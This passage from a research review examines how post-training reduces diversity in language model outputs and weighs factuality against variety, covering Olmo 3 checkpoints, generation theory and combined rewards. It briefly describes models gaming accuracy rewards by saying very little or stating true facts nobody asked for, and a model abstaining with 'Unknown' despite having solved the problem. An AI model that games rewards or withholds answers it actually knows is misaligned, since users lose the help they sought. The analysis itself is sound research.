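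It is less clear how much of the narrowing comes from the preference objective. In recent experiments, much of it happened during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training started, and the results suggest that the training data matters as well as the method.

### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked output diversity across the training stages of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage. They compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, from three training paths that start from the same base model.

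The Think models reason at length before they answer. They went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct models, which answer directly, went through the same three stages, but their supervised fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint and used 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

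Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. To measure semantic diversity, Karouzos and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between pairs of embeddings. The result is 0 if all 16 answers mean the same thing. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning.

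The table shows how much diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed far more from Instruct than from Think, partly because Think had less left to remove. But it also removed a larger share of what each had left, about 37% for Instruct and 11% for Think.

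In Think's stories, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while a measure of varied vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the narrowing is easy to miss from the wording alone.

### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

In the story task, the tuned models improved on one meaning of helpfulness but got worse on the other. A language model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, but their semantic diversity was about 63% lower. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, while the tuned models' were only as varied as about 2.6. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

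Semantic diversity on the story task fell as follows:

| Checkpoint | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| After DPO | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.199 | 0.202 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 88% of the total loss in Think and 78% in Instruct. The average over all tasks therefore overstates DPO's effect on Instruct's stories.

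The 97% win rate is less impressive than it sounds because the base model is easy to beat. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) left the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model out of its comparison because the model did not write coherent stories. Incoherent texts also tend to differ from each other, so part of the 63% may be variety that no reader would miss.

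The judge is another weak point. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human evaluators who didn't know each story's source found significant differences between human and machine writing on only two of 11 dimensions of creativity. A language model's scores differed significantly on all 11. Karouzos and colleagues treat their own judge's scores on creative tasks as supplementary evidence.

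### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

When a model stops giving wrong answers, its answers become more alike, which is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues separate this effect from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If the first figure fell from 0.30 to 0.10 during training and the second fell from 0.20 to 0.08, they would count 60% of the loss (0.12 of 0.20) as real narrowing and attribute the rest to the removal of errors.

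| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Python code (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python code (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The split is approximate because a problem counts toward the second figure only if a model solves it at least twice, and weak models do that on fewer and probably easier problems than strong ones. Still, the range is wide enough to show that a fall in diversity means different things on different tasks.

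On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model got about 8.5 of 16 answers right, and the tuned models about 15. This clearly helps anyone who asks once, but it leaves little to gain from asking again. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, as one would expect when that answer is often wrong.

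Stories have no correct answers, so this method cannot show how much of the 63% loss came from bad stories and how much from good ones. The same is true of questions about contested values, where the loss was larger. On PRISM, the source of the earlier example about the South African president, both final models lost about 78% of the base model's diversity.

### Training data and the objective

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the training data largely determines the stage at which a model loses diversity. Think and Instruct were trained with the same methods in the same order, yet Think lost nearly everything at the first stage, while Instruct lost a large part at the second. Imitating two teachers gives a model a narrow set of answers to copy. When Instruct's developers trained the narrowed Think checkpoint on examples from more sources, it recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity,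 even though they again used supervised fine-tuning.

They also tested whether reasoning first caused the loss of diversity by making the Think models skip it, and concluded that this never restores diversity. Their figures don't fully support that. Without reasoning, diversity on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and on stories it rose from 0.199 to 0.245. The recovery on summaries may not be worth having, because summary quality fell sharply on at least one of the other datasets, but the stories hardly got worse.

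The design can't rule out the objective as a cause. The two datasets differ in more than the number of teachers, and the lines are not independent because Instruct started from a Think checkpoint. Both lines also finished with roughly the same diversity, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how sharply a model narrows, but that raising its final diversity probably requires a different objective.

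The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety, but this does not prove that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. They kept it partly because training had changed them so little. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their rewards also never covered creative writing.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) suggests how data and objective could together make models' stories repetitive. Hamilton and Mimno sampled 20,000 stories from four current models with five prompts, and found that 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them, including names such as Elias and Elara, settings such as lighthouses, and professions such as clockmaker. These words are rare in published literature and pretraining data, but they occur in preference data that all current models have probably used. Even so,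 lighthouse stories are a small share of the stories in post-training data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small dataset can have a disproportionate effect when a powerful alignment algorithm amplifies it. On this account, the data determines which kind of story the model favours, and sharpening makes the model write it nearly every time.

### How supervised fine-tuning narrows a model

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, but it makes the model cover only the answers in its data. If a dataset contains one story for a prompt, the loss penalises probability assigned to any other story.

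Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on six general models from different families. They trained the models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, without a preference stage, and then had them continue short stories. In the table, overlap measures how many words and phrases the responses to one prompt share, on a scale from 0 to 100, so a lower score means more varied responses. Quality is a language model's rating from 0 to 5. TOFU is their proposed replacement for the usual training loss.

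| Model | Before: overlap, quality | Ordinary fine-tuning | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4, 3.9 | 22.5, 4.8 | 12.7, 4.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3, 3.7 | 24.5, 4.8 | 11.9, 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5, 3.5 | 22.6, 4.7 | 11.2, 4.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9, 2.9 | 22.3, 4.6 | 12.7, 4.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved quality everywhere and roughly doubled the overlap for three of these four models. The only exception among the six was Qwen-3-8B, which had already been post-trained and kept producing step-by-step reasoning instead of continuing the story.

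Klypa and Cherednichenko blame two mechanisms. The model ignores patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. TOFU (tempered focal loss) combines remedies for both.

To counter the neglect of rare patterns, TOFU borrows from focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty on each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives that token. With γ = 2, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01 and one with probability 0.2 gets 0.64, so training concentrates on what the model hasn't learned. To counter forgetting, TOFU compares the examples with a sharpened copy of the model's token probabilities. Suppose the examples favour one token over another by 9 to 1. Ordinary training pushes the model's odds toward 9 to 1. If the loss squares the probabilities first, the model already fits the examples at 3 to 1, so training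 puts less pressure on it to become more concentrated.

TOFU brought the overlap back to about the base model's level and lowered quality by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Averaged over the models, accuracy on ARC and MMLU, two multiple-choice knowledge tests, stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. This is some evidence that facts and variety can coexist, but these tests don't measure whether the more varied free text contains more false statements.

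The results in mathematics are less favorable. For Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, TOFU raised the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered the average success rate from 60.1% to 46.8%. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe success rates as stagnant or slightly declining, which is fair for most of their nine comparisons but not for this one. Soft Preference Learning's gains on hard problems also came with weaker single attempts.

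### Preference training adds a loss of its own

Supervised fine-tuning is only part of the explanation. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off 3,353 published stories partway through, most of them from *The New Yorker*, and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue them. They then compared the continuations with the original human text. The table shows results for the *New Yorker* stories. Variation between stories is given relative to the human texts. Variation within a story is measured across five continuations of the same opening and given relative to the base model.

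| Checkpoint | Variation in style between stories | Variation in style within a story |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.03 | 1.00 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After DPO and reinforcement learning | about 0.5 | 0.37–0.43 |

The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did, so some narrowing was an improvement. Supervised fine-tuning brought the variation between stories close to the human level, and DPO then reduced it well below that. When the model continued the same opening several times, most of the loss of variation came with DPO. In the Olmo 3 stories, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss, but the two experiments used different models, and this one measured style while the Olmo 3 experiment measured meaning.

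The content also became flatter. Sentences expressing conflict made up about 47% of the base model's continuations, 20% of the human ones and 7.5% of the final model's. Emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13% in the base model to 45% in the final model, compared with 29% in the human continuations. Li and colleagues did not test whether readers notice or mind these differences, so the results don't show that the stories are worse.

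### Sameness across models

Switching models may not help much when a user is tired of one model's stories. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per request from each model.

The study used embeddings to measure how similar responses were, on a scale where responses to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Some matched word for word, as when two Qwen models answered a request for a motto about success and wealth with the same line, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

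In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic, format and tone even if their ideas differ. In responses shared by Jiang and colleagues, they found that pairs expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling rule meant to increase variety. That share is still two to three times as high, so a real effect remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison implies.

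Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had seen two groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer's team had a language model label the original responses and found rivers in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%. In 750 responses from 15 newer models, rivers appeared in 80.5%. The description of two groups was wrong, but the new figures don't suggest that the answers were more varied.

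The dispute lacks a set of human answers for comparison. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and a hundred people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline.

*Artificial Hivemind* also has evidence about rewards, which bears more directly on the preference objective. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item, and compared them with scores from reward models and language-model judges. The scores agreed less well with the average human rating when responses were similar in quality or divided the raters. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since any scoring method correlates less well when the true differences are small. But errors on near-ties matter in training. At β = 0.1,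 a mistaken reward gap of 0.2 between two equally good stories multiplies the odds in favour of one by about seven.

### What human readers find

Thennal D K and Hatzel added the human comparison that *Artificial Hivemind* lacked. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short stories in reply to prompts. For each prompt, they chose human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. They paired stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the second author was unlikely to have copied the first. Ten models then wrote stories for the same prompts.

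Human annotators read a reference story and two candidates, then chose the candidate whose plot was closer to the reference. Two annotators judged each of 100 sets and agreed on 86%.

| Reference story | Candidates | Annotators' choice |
|---|---|---|
| By a model | Same model or a person | Same model, 100% (7 sets) |
| By a model | Another model or a person | Other model, 91% (28 sets) |
| By a person | Another person or a model | Model, 73% (11 sets) |

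The second row is the fairest test because it compares different models with different people. The first row compares one model with itself, and a single human author might also repeat favourite plots. The third row is the most surprising, but it rests on only 22 judgements. It suggests that a model's story resembles a typical human story more than two human stories resemble each other. An automatic measure that agreed with the annotators 82% of the time gave a similar result on the full set. When the reference and one candidate were human, it picked the human candidate only 31% of the time.

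The study included Olmo 3 checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The checkpoint with only supervised fine-tuning repeated its own plots least. When the sampling temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the rate at which a small trained classifier matched that checkpoint's stories with each other fell from 99% to 77%, while the rates for the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints barely changed. This suggests that preference training both narrows a model's stories and makes the narrowing harder to undo by raising the sampling temperature.

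Asking models for variety has mixed results. Thennal D K and Hatzel gave models all the earlier stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories remained much closer to each other than to human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues had somewhat more success with metaphors. Their strongest rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to avoid what most language models would write, cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of the responses they could classify. But they found no reliable increase in the number of different ideas, and they did not measure quality.

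*CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes a method for training variety back in, which combines base and tuned models to produce examples, then fine-tunes a single model on them. Human raters found that model's outputs more creative than those of ordinary tuned models in 70.3% of comparisons. This supports the aim of having one final model for both purposes, though rating one output as more creative than another doesn't show that a set of outputs is more varied.

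### Does reducing hallucination reduce creativity?

If creative writing depends on unlikely associations, and hallucinations are unlikely associations that happen to be false, then suppressing one might suppress the other. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected this and tested three existing methods of reducing hallucination:

- Chain of Verification (CoVe) is a prompting method. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them and revises the draft.
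- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) changes how the model picks each token. It subtracts the predictions of an earlier layer of the network from those of the final layer, which favours information that emerges late in the computation.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

Banerjee and colleagues used two benchmarks, NeoCoder and CS4. NeoCoder has 199 programming problems and progressively forbids common techniques. CS4 has story-writing tasks with up to 39 constraints. On each, they measured convergent creativity, which means solving the task within its rules, and divergent creativity, which means producing something unusual. For code, the convergent score is the share of programs that pass all tests and avoid the forbidden techniques, and the divergent score is the share of techniques that no human solution in the dataset used.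 For stories, the convergent score multiplies coherence by the share of constraints met, and the divergent score is higher when fewer word sequences repeat.

| Method | Divergent score, code | Divergent score, stories | Convergent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B, −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% for Llama 1B and 8B, about +2% for Mistral 7B | Little change |
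| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | About −8% for Llama 1B, −2% to −3% for the others | Little change |
| RAG | Between −5% and +3%, with no clear direction | Not tested | Little change |

The percentages are changes relative to the same model without the method. Most are small, but CoVe and DoLa move creativity in opposite directions, which counts against a general rule that fewer hallucinations mean less creativity. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that CoVe's questions lead a model to consider alternatives, and that DoLa subtracts the early layers, where more exploratory associations form. In support of the second idea, they found that early layers predicted divergent answers best, and that strengthening the layers most associated with creativity raised divergent scores without lowering convergent ones.

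The divergent scores are a poor measure of the kind of variety that sharpening removes. The code score counts an unusual technique even if the program fails, and the story score is based on repeated phrases within a story. Neither compares several answers to the same prompt, so a model could score well on both while giving every user nearly the same story.

CoVe, DoLa and RAG work through prompting, decoding and retrieval, and leave the model's weights unchanged. An operator can switch them on for a factual question and off for a story. Preference training changes the weights the model uses for both, so results from these methods don't show how rewarding accuracy would affect its stories.

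## Does theory show that avoiding errors must cost variety?

Theory shows that avoiding every error requires giving up some variety when examples alone are not enough to determine which outputs are valid. It does not show that a model must write less varied stories to get dates right.

### Learning from valid examples alone

The relevant theorems use a model that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. The generator has a list of candidate languages that includes the target, but it isn't told which one is the target. An opponent reveals the target's strings one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal them all. After each example, the generator outputs a string that the opponent has not yet revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether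 that string belongs to the target. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the target.

A generator is consistent if it produces only valid strings, and it has breadth if it can produce all of them. Either property is easy to achieve alone. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out that a generator that can output every possible string has full breadth, and one that only repeats its training examples is consistent. Kleinberg and Mullainathan rule out such repetition by requiring new strings.

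Numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the first example is 12. This rules out the multiples of 8 and of every higher power of two. Multiples of 4 belong to all three remaining candidates, so they are safe whatever the target is. But if the target is the even numbers, a generator that keeps to multiples of 4 never produces 2, 6 or 10.

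Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm is cautious in the same way. It keeps a nested series of candidate languages that fit the examples and generates from the smallest. They prove that this works for every countable list of languages, meaning one whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Any collection of languages that computer programs can define is countable. But the set of strings the algorithm uses may keep shrinking until it is a very small fraction of the target language.

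In the multiples example, the loss is temporary. If the target is the even numbers, the opponent must eventually reveal 2, 6 or another number that rules out the multiples of 4. The smallest remaining candidate is then the target, and the generator can safely output any number in it. A collection is identifiable if a learner can always eventually work out the target this way.

Other collections are not identifiable. Suppose the candidates are all the integers and, for each starting point, the integers from there upward. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. The target could be "0 and upward", so a consistent generator must eventually stop using negative numbers. When it does, the opponent reveals −1 and then continues upward until the generator stops using numbers below −1. Then the opponent reveals −2, and so on. If this goes on forever, the opponent reveals every integer, so the target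 was all the integers, and the generator kept returning to a set that left out infinitely many of them. If at some stage the generator does not narrow its range, the opponent never moves on, and the generator keeps risking errors.

### The impossibility theorem

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a general version of this result for examples drawn at random from the target. They call a generator consistent if the chance that it can output anything invalid, or anything already seen, falls to zero as the number of examples grows. A generator has breadth if the chance that it can output every unseen valid string rises to one. For any countable collection that is not identifiable, no generator in a broad class achieves both consistency and breadth. Consistency alone is possible for every countable collection, and the chance of failure can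 fall exponentially with the number of examples.

The class consists of generators for which some procedure can decide whether a string has a non-zero probability. Models that generate one token at a time qualify, because the procedure only has to multiply the token probabilities. A follow-up paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), removes this condition and shows that some generator can combine consistency with full breadth if and only if the collection is identifiable.

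Few interesting collections of languages can be identified from valid examples. Even the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, cannot be. The set of all true statements is surely no easier to identify.

The definitions are strict, though. Unless software cuts off unlikely tokens, a language model gives every string some probability, so by these definitions it has full breadth and no consistency. A false statement with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as one with a probability of one half. Users notice how often a model is wrong or repetitive, and one that is rarely wrong and usually varied would satisfy most of them. Kalavasis and colleagues cite experiments with small models on artificial grammars as a sign that such an imperfect balance is possible.

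For some collections, it helps to require only "approximate breadth", which lets the generator leave out a finite number of valid strings. Suppose the target is either all the positive integers or all of them except one. No finite set of examples can show whether a number is missing, so full breadth is impossible. But a generator that outputs only numbers above t after seeing t examples will eventually avoid the missing number, and it leaves out only finitely many others. This doesn't work for the collection with different starting points, or for the regular languages. The generator must also keep changing. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if it has to settle on a fixed set of outputs, approximate breadth is exactly as hard as full breadth.

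Negative examples make a much bigger difference. If the examples include invalid strings, labelled as such, every countable collection becomes identifiable, and consistency and breadth are possible together. The generator uses the first candidate on its list that agrees with all the labels so far, and each wrong candidate ahead of the target eventually contradicts a label. In the collection with different starting points, two labels are enough to identify the target. If 0 is valid and −1 is not, the target is "0 and upward".

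Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training on human feedback. The argument fits verifiable rewards better than preferences, because a reward of 0 marks an answer as wrong, while a preference only ranks one answer above another. A rejected story may still be good, and a preferred answer may give the wrong date. The proof also assumes that every possible string eventually gets a correct label, which no real dataset provides.

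### Partial breadth and occasional errors

Full breadth is an all-or-nothing standard, so later work measures the share of the target a generator can cover. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, build on their earlier proof that, for any countable collection, a consistent generator can cover at least half of the target. No higher guarantee is possible, because the generator and its opponent take turns and the generator cannot reuse a string. The opponent can therefore claim about half of the target's strings even if the generator is given the target.

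This result does not contradict the impossibility theorem. The result applies to everything the generator outputs over an endless stream of new examples, while the theorem applies to what the generator could output at a single moment, which is closer to the situation of a finished model.

Covering half of the target overall can still leave large gaps, so Kleinberg and Wei also measure coverage within every sufficiently large region, which might correspond to a topic or style. By this measure, the guaranteed share falls to zero for some collections. When strings are points in two or more dimensions, the generator that does best for one possible target may have to do worse for another, so design becomes "intrinsically multi-objective". However, the competing objectives are to do well on different possible targets, not on facts and stories.

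Allowing occasional errors can increase coverage. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, let the generator make errors forever, as long as their share of its outputs falls to zero. This helps when the opponent permanently withholds much of the target. If the examples reveal almost none of the target, their generator's coverage approaches 100%, while the best known guarantee without continuing errors approaches zero. They also show that if the generator may repeat strings in some fixed share of its outputs, it can cover essentially the whole target with a vanishing error rate.

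In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) rank strings by how plausible or simple they are, and count a string toward coverage only if the generator produces it by a deadline that depends on its rank. For some collections, any generator that eventually stops making errors covers a share of zero in the worst case, however generous the deadlines. This is because the opponent can show examples from only a small part of the target for so long that a cautious generator misses the deadlines for nearly everything else.

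A generator that keeps making occasional errors can cover half of the target on time, as long as the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank. Suppose the string ranked i is due by step i². By step 10,000, only the first 100 strings are due, so about 100 risky guesses could cover them, or 1% of the outputs. By step 1,000,000, that share falls to 0.1%. If the string ranked i were due by step 2i instead, 5,000 strings would be due by step 10,000. Risky guesses would then make up half of the outputs, and the error rate could not fall to zero. Ganju and colleagues prove that timely coverage with a vanishing error rate is impossible in general under such deadlines.

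Allowing a generator to make errors does not always let it achieve more breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, construct a collection of languages for which a generator can avoid errors but cannot guarantee covering more than a zero share of the target language, however many errors it is allowed. The collection is uncountable, so it must include languages that no computer program can define.

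### Stable text without lost diversity

The trade-off also appears when a model writes long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy during generation with its log loss (the usual text-prediction penalty) on human text, and calls the model entropy calibrated if the two are equal. If entropy is too high, the text tends to become incoherent, and if it is too low, the text becomes repetitive.

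In base models, entropy per token rises as the text gets longer, because the model's own slightly odd choices become input for later ones. Larger models are only a little better on ordinary text, where the calibration error scales roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger has an error about 11% smaller. On code, the exponent is about −0.3, so the same increase in size halves the error.

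The usual remedies are to lower the temperature or cut off unlikely tokens. These stabilise the text but raise the log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues use this loss to measure lost diversity, because it is high when a model gives little probability to things people write. They found that instruction tuning has the same effect, and that it left some of the largest models with too little entropy.

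They also prove that this tradeoff is avoidable in principle. Raising the probabilities of whole texts to a suitable power calibrates a model without increasing its log loss, but this requires a calculation over every possible text. Their procedure approximates that calculation one token at a time, making a token less likely if it tends to lead to high-entropy text. As in the earlier example with two-token answers, the best first token depends on what can follow it. The proof assumes accurate predictions of future entropy, and the procedure is impractical as it stands because it needs a separate predictor for each position and each candidate token.

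The theorem also concerns coherence, not truth. Human text contains misconceptions, and a model can repeat them while matching that text's entropy and log loss. But the theorem does show that long, stable text need not be less diverse.

### From one unknown language to many prompts

A chatbot's prompt usually makes clear whether the user wants fact or invention, but the basic theorems don't include prompts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their model by treating a prompt as the beginning of a string that the generator must complete, and Kalavasis and colleagues note that most of their own results also hold in this setting. The limit therefore still applies with prompts, but they can confine it to some requests.

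Uncertainty about one kind of prompt doesn't have to reduce variety on another, as one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples illustrates. Two candidate languages use only the letters a and b, and both contain every string that begins with a. Of the strings that begin with b, one language contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. They use the example to show that no fixed number of sample strings is always enough, since the opponent can show only strings that begin with a and then give b as the prompt. But the generator can use every string that begins with a from the outset, however little it knows about those that begin with b.

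Requests for stories are mostly like the prompt a. When a DPO-trained model named both of its doctors Amelia, hundreds of other names would have been equally valid, and it needed no further facts to use them. The impossibility theorem cannot explain that kind of sameness. A question about a year has only one right answer, so there is no variety to lose. Avoiding errors does conflict with variety when a request has many valid answers and the model is unsure which ones are valid, as with little-known facts about a small town. A model that took no risks would keep repeating the few facts it was sure of.

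The generator in the theorems must also produce a new string at every turn, while a chatbot can abstain. Complete abstention avoids errors by giving up coverage, as in Kalavasis and colleagues' extreme example of a model that never hallucinates because it only outputs "I am a language model". But *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, also describes partial abstention, in which a model says that it cannot answer and then offers a guess. *AbstentionBench* (2025) likewise counts a clear statement of high uncertainty as abstention. A chatbot can therefore mention a doubtful fact without asserting it, which the generator cannot do because each of its strings is simply valid or invalid.

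A model can also lose correct answers by abstaining when it isn't really uncertain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a logic problem that gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, solved in five correct steps. When the prompt offered "Unknown" as an answer, the model chose that instead.

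## Can one combined reward raise factuality without lowering helpfulness?

A combined reward can make long answers more accurate without making individual answers less helpful, at least for small open models on fact-seeking prompts. Besides the reward for accuracy, training needs either a reward for quality or a strong enough penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without either, models learn to say very little or to state true facts the user didn't ask for.

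### Three ways to combine two rewards

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

reward = factuality + μ × helpfulness

The weight μ sets how much factuality the model can give up for a gain in helpfulness without lowering its combined reward. Suppose factuality is the share of claims that are true, and helpfulness is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the reference model's and 0 if not. At μ = 0.1, an answer that is 80% true and wins the comparison scores 0.9, the same as one that is 90% true and loses. The model can therefore accept more errors to be more helpful, or be less helpful to avoid errors, whenever the trade raises the combined reward.

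A developer can set a floor on helpfulness instead of choosing the exchange rate μ directly. Training then maximises factuality while keeping average helpfulness at or above some level, such as the reference model's. In practice, training can raise μ while helpfulness is below the floor and lower it while helpfulness is above. In the idealised case, some fixed μ would lead to the same model, so a floor doesn't make better models possible. But it is easier to specify "no less helpful than before" than to guess the right μ. Because the floor applies to an average, good answers to some prompts can hide bad answers to others.

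An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the answer meets every condition and 0 if it doesn't, so the model can't offset an error by adding detail. But an answer with one error scores the same as an answer with ten, and if every answer in a GRPO group contains an error, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Why rewards for accuracy favour short answers

Factual precision is the share of checkable claims in a response that are true. Suppose a model can make ten claims that are each 99% likely to be true and ten that are each 80% likely. If it makes all 20, its expected precision is 0.895. Leaving out the weaker ten raises expected precision to 0.99 but removes eight true claims on average. Any claim less certain than the average of the others lowers expected precision, so a model that maximises precision alone should keep only its safest claims, even if they tell the reader almost nothing.

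An all-or-nothing reward is harsher on long answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, five claims are all true 77% of the time, and 20 claims only 36%. Every claim that is less than certain lowers the chance of a reward, and an answer with no claims can't fail.

The KL penalty works against this. Because error-free answers all earn the same reward, the optimal model at a small β keeps them in the reference model's proportions and gives almost nothing else. If the reference model writes five-claim and 20-claim answers equally often, the optimum depends on how accurate it is:

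| Accuracy per claim | 5 claims all true | 20 claims all true | Share of short answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 54% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 68% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 97% |

In theory, then, an all-or-nothing reward shortens answers mainly on subjects the model knows badly, which is where most readers would want shorter answers.

### Binary RAR

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested an all-or-nothing reward called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two reasoning models that had already been fully post-trained.

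The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and GPT-4.1 selected the ones involving checkable facts. For each prompt, the researchers searched the web in advance and stored up to ten pages. During training, a keyword search finds the eight stored passages most relevant to the model's response. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole response with those passages. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't, and GRPO maximises this reward minus a KL penalty.

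A claim fails the check only if the stored pages contradict it, so a true claim can pass even when the search misses the evidence for it. But an invented detail also passes if it is too obscure for those pages to contradict.

The main baseline was a continuous reward from VeriScore, an existing method that splits a response into claims and calculates the share that retrieved documents support. The researchers also tried DPO on pairs of more and less factual responses, and a reward from a language model that rated overall quality from 0 to 10.

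The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Biography tests accounts of people's lives, and WildHallucination covers a wider range of subjects. On AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, a language model judges the quality of responses to general requests.

| Training | False claims, Biography | False claims, WildHallucination | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
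| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Quality judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

The paper's headline figure is a 39.3% cut in long-form hallucination, based on the average of the first two columns, which fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The fall from 76.2% to 45.8% cited in the introduction is for Biography alone.

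The AlpacaEval score fell by 0.8 points (1.4%) with Binary RAR and by 12.5 points (22.8%) with the VeriScore reward. The two rewards removed almost the same share of false claims on WildHallucination, so Binary RAR's advantage there was entirely in helpfulness. The advantage was smaller for Qwen3-4B, whose AlpacaEval score fell from 41.7 to 38.4 with the VeriScore reward and rose to 43.0 with Binary RAR.

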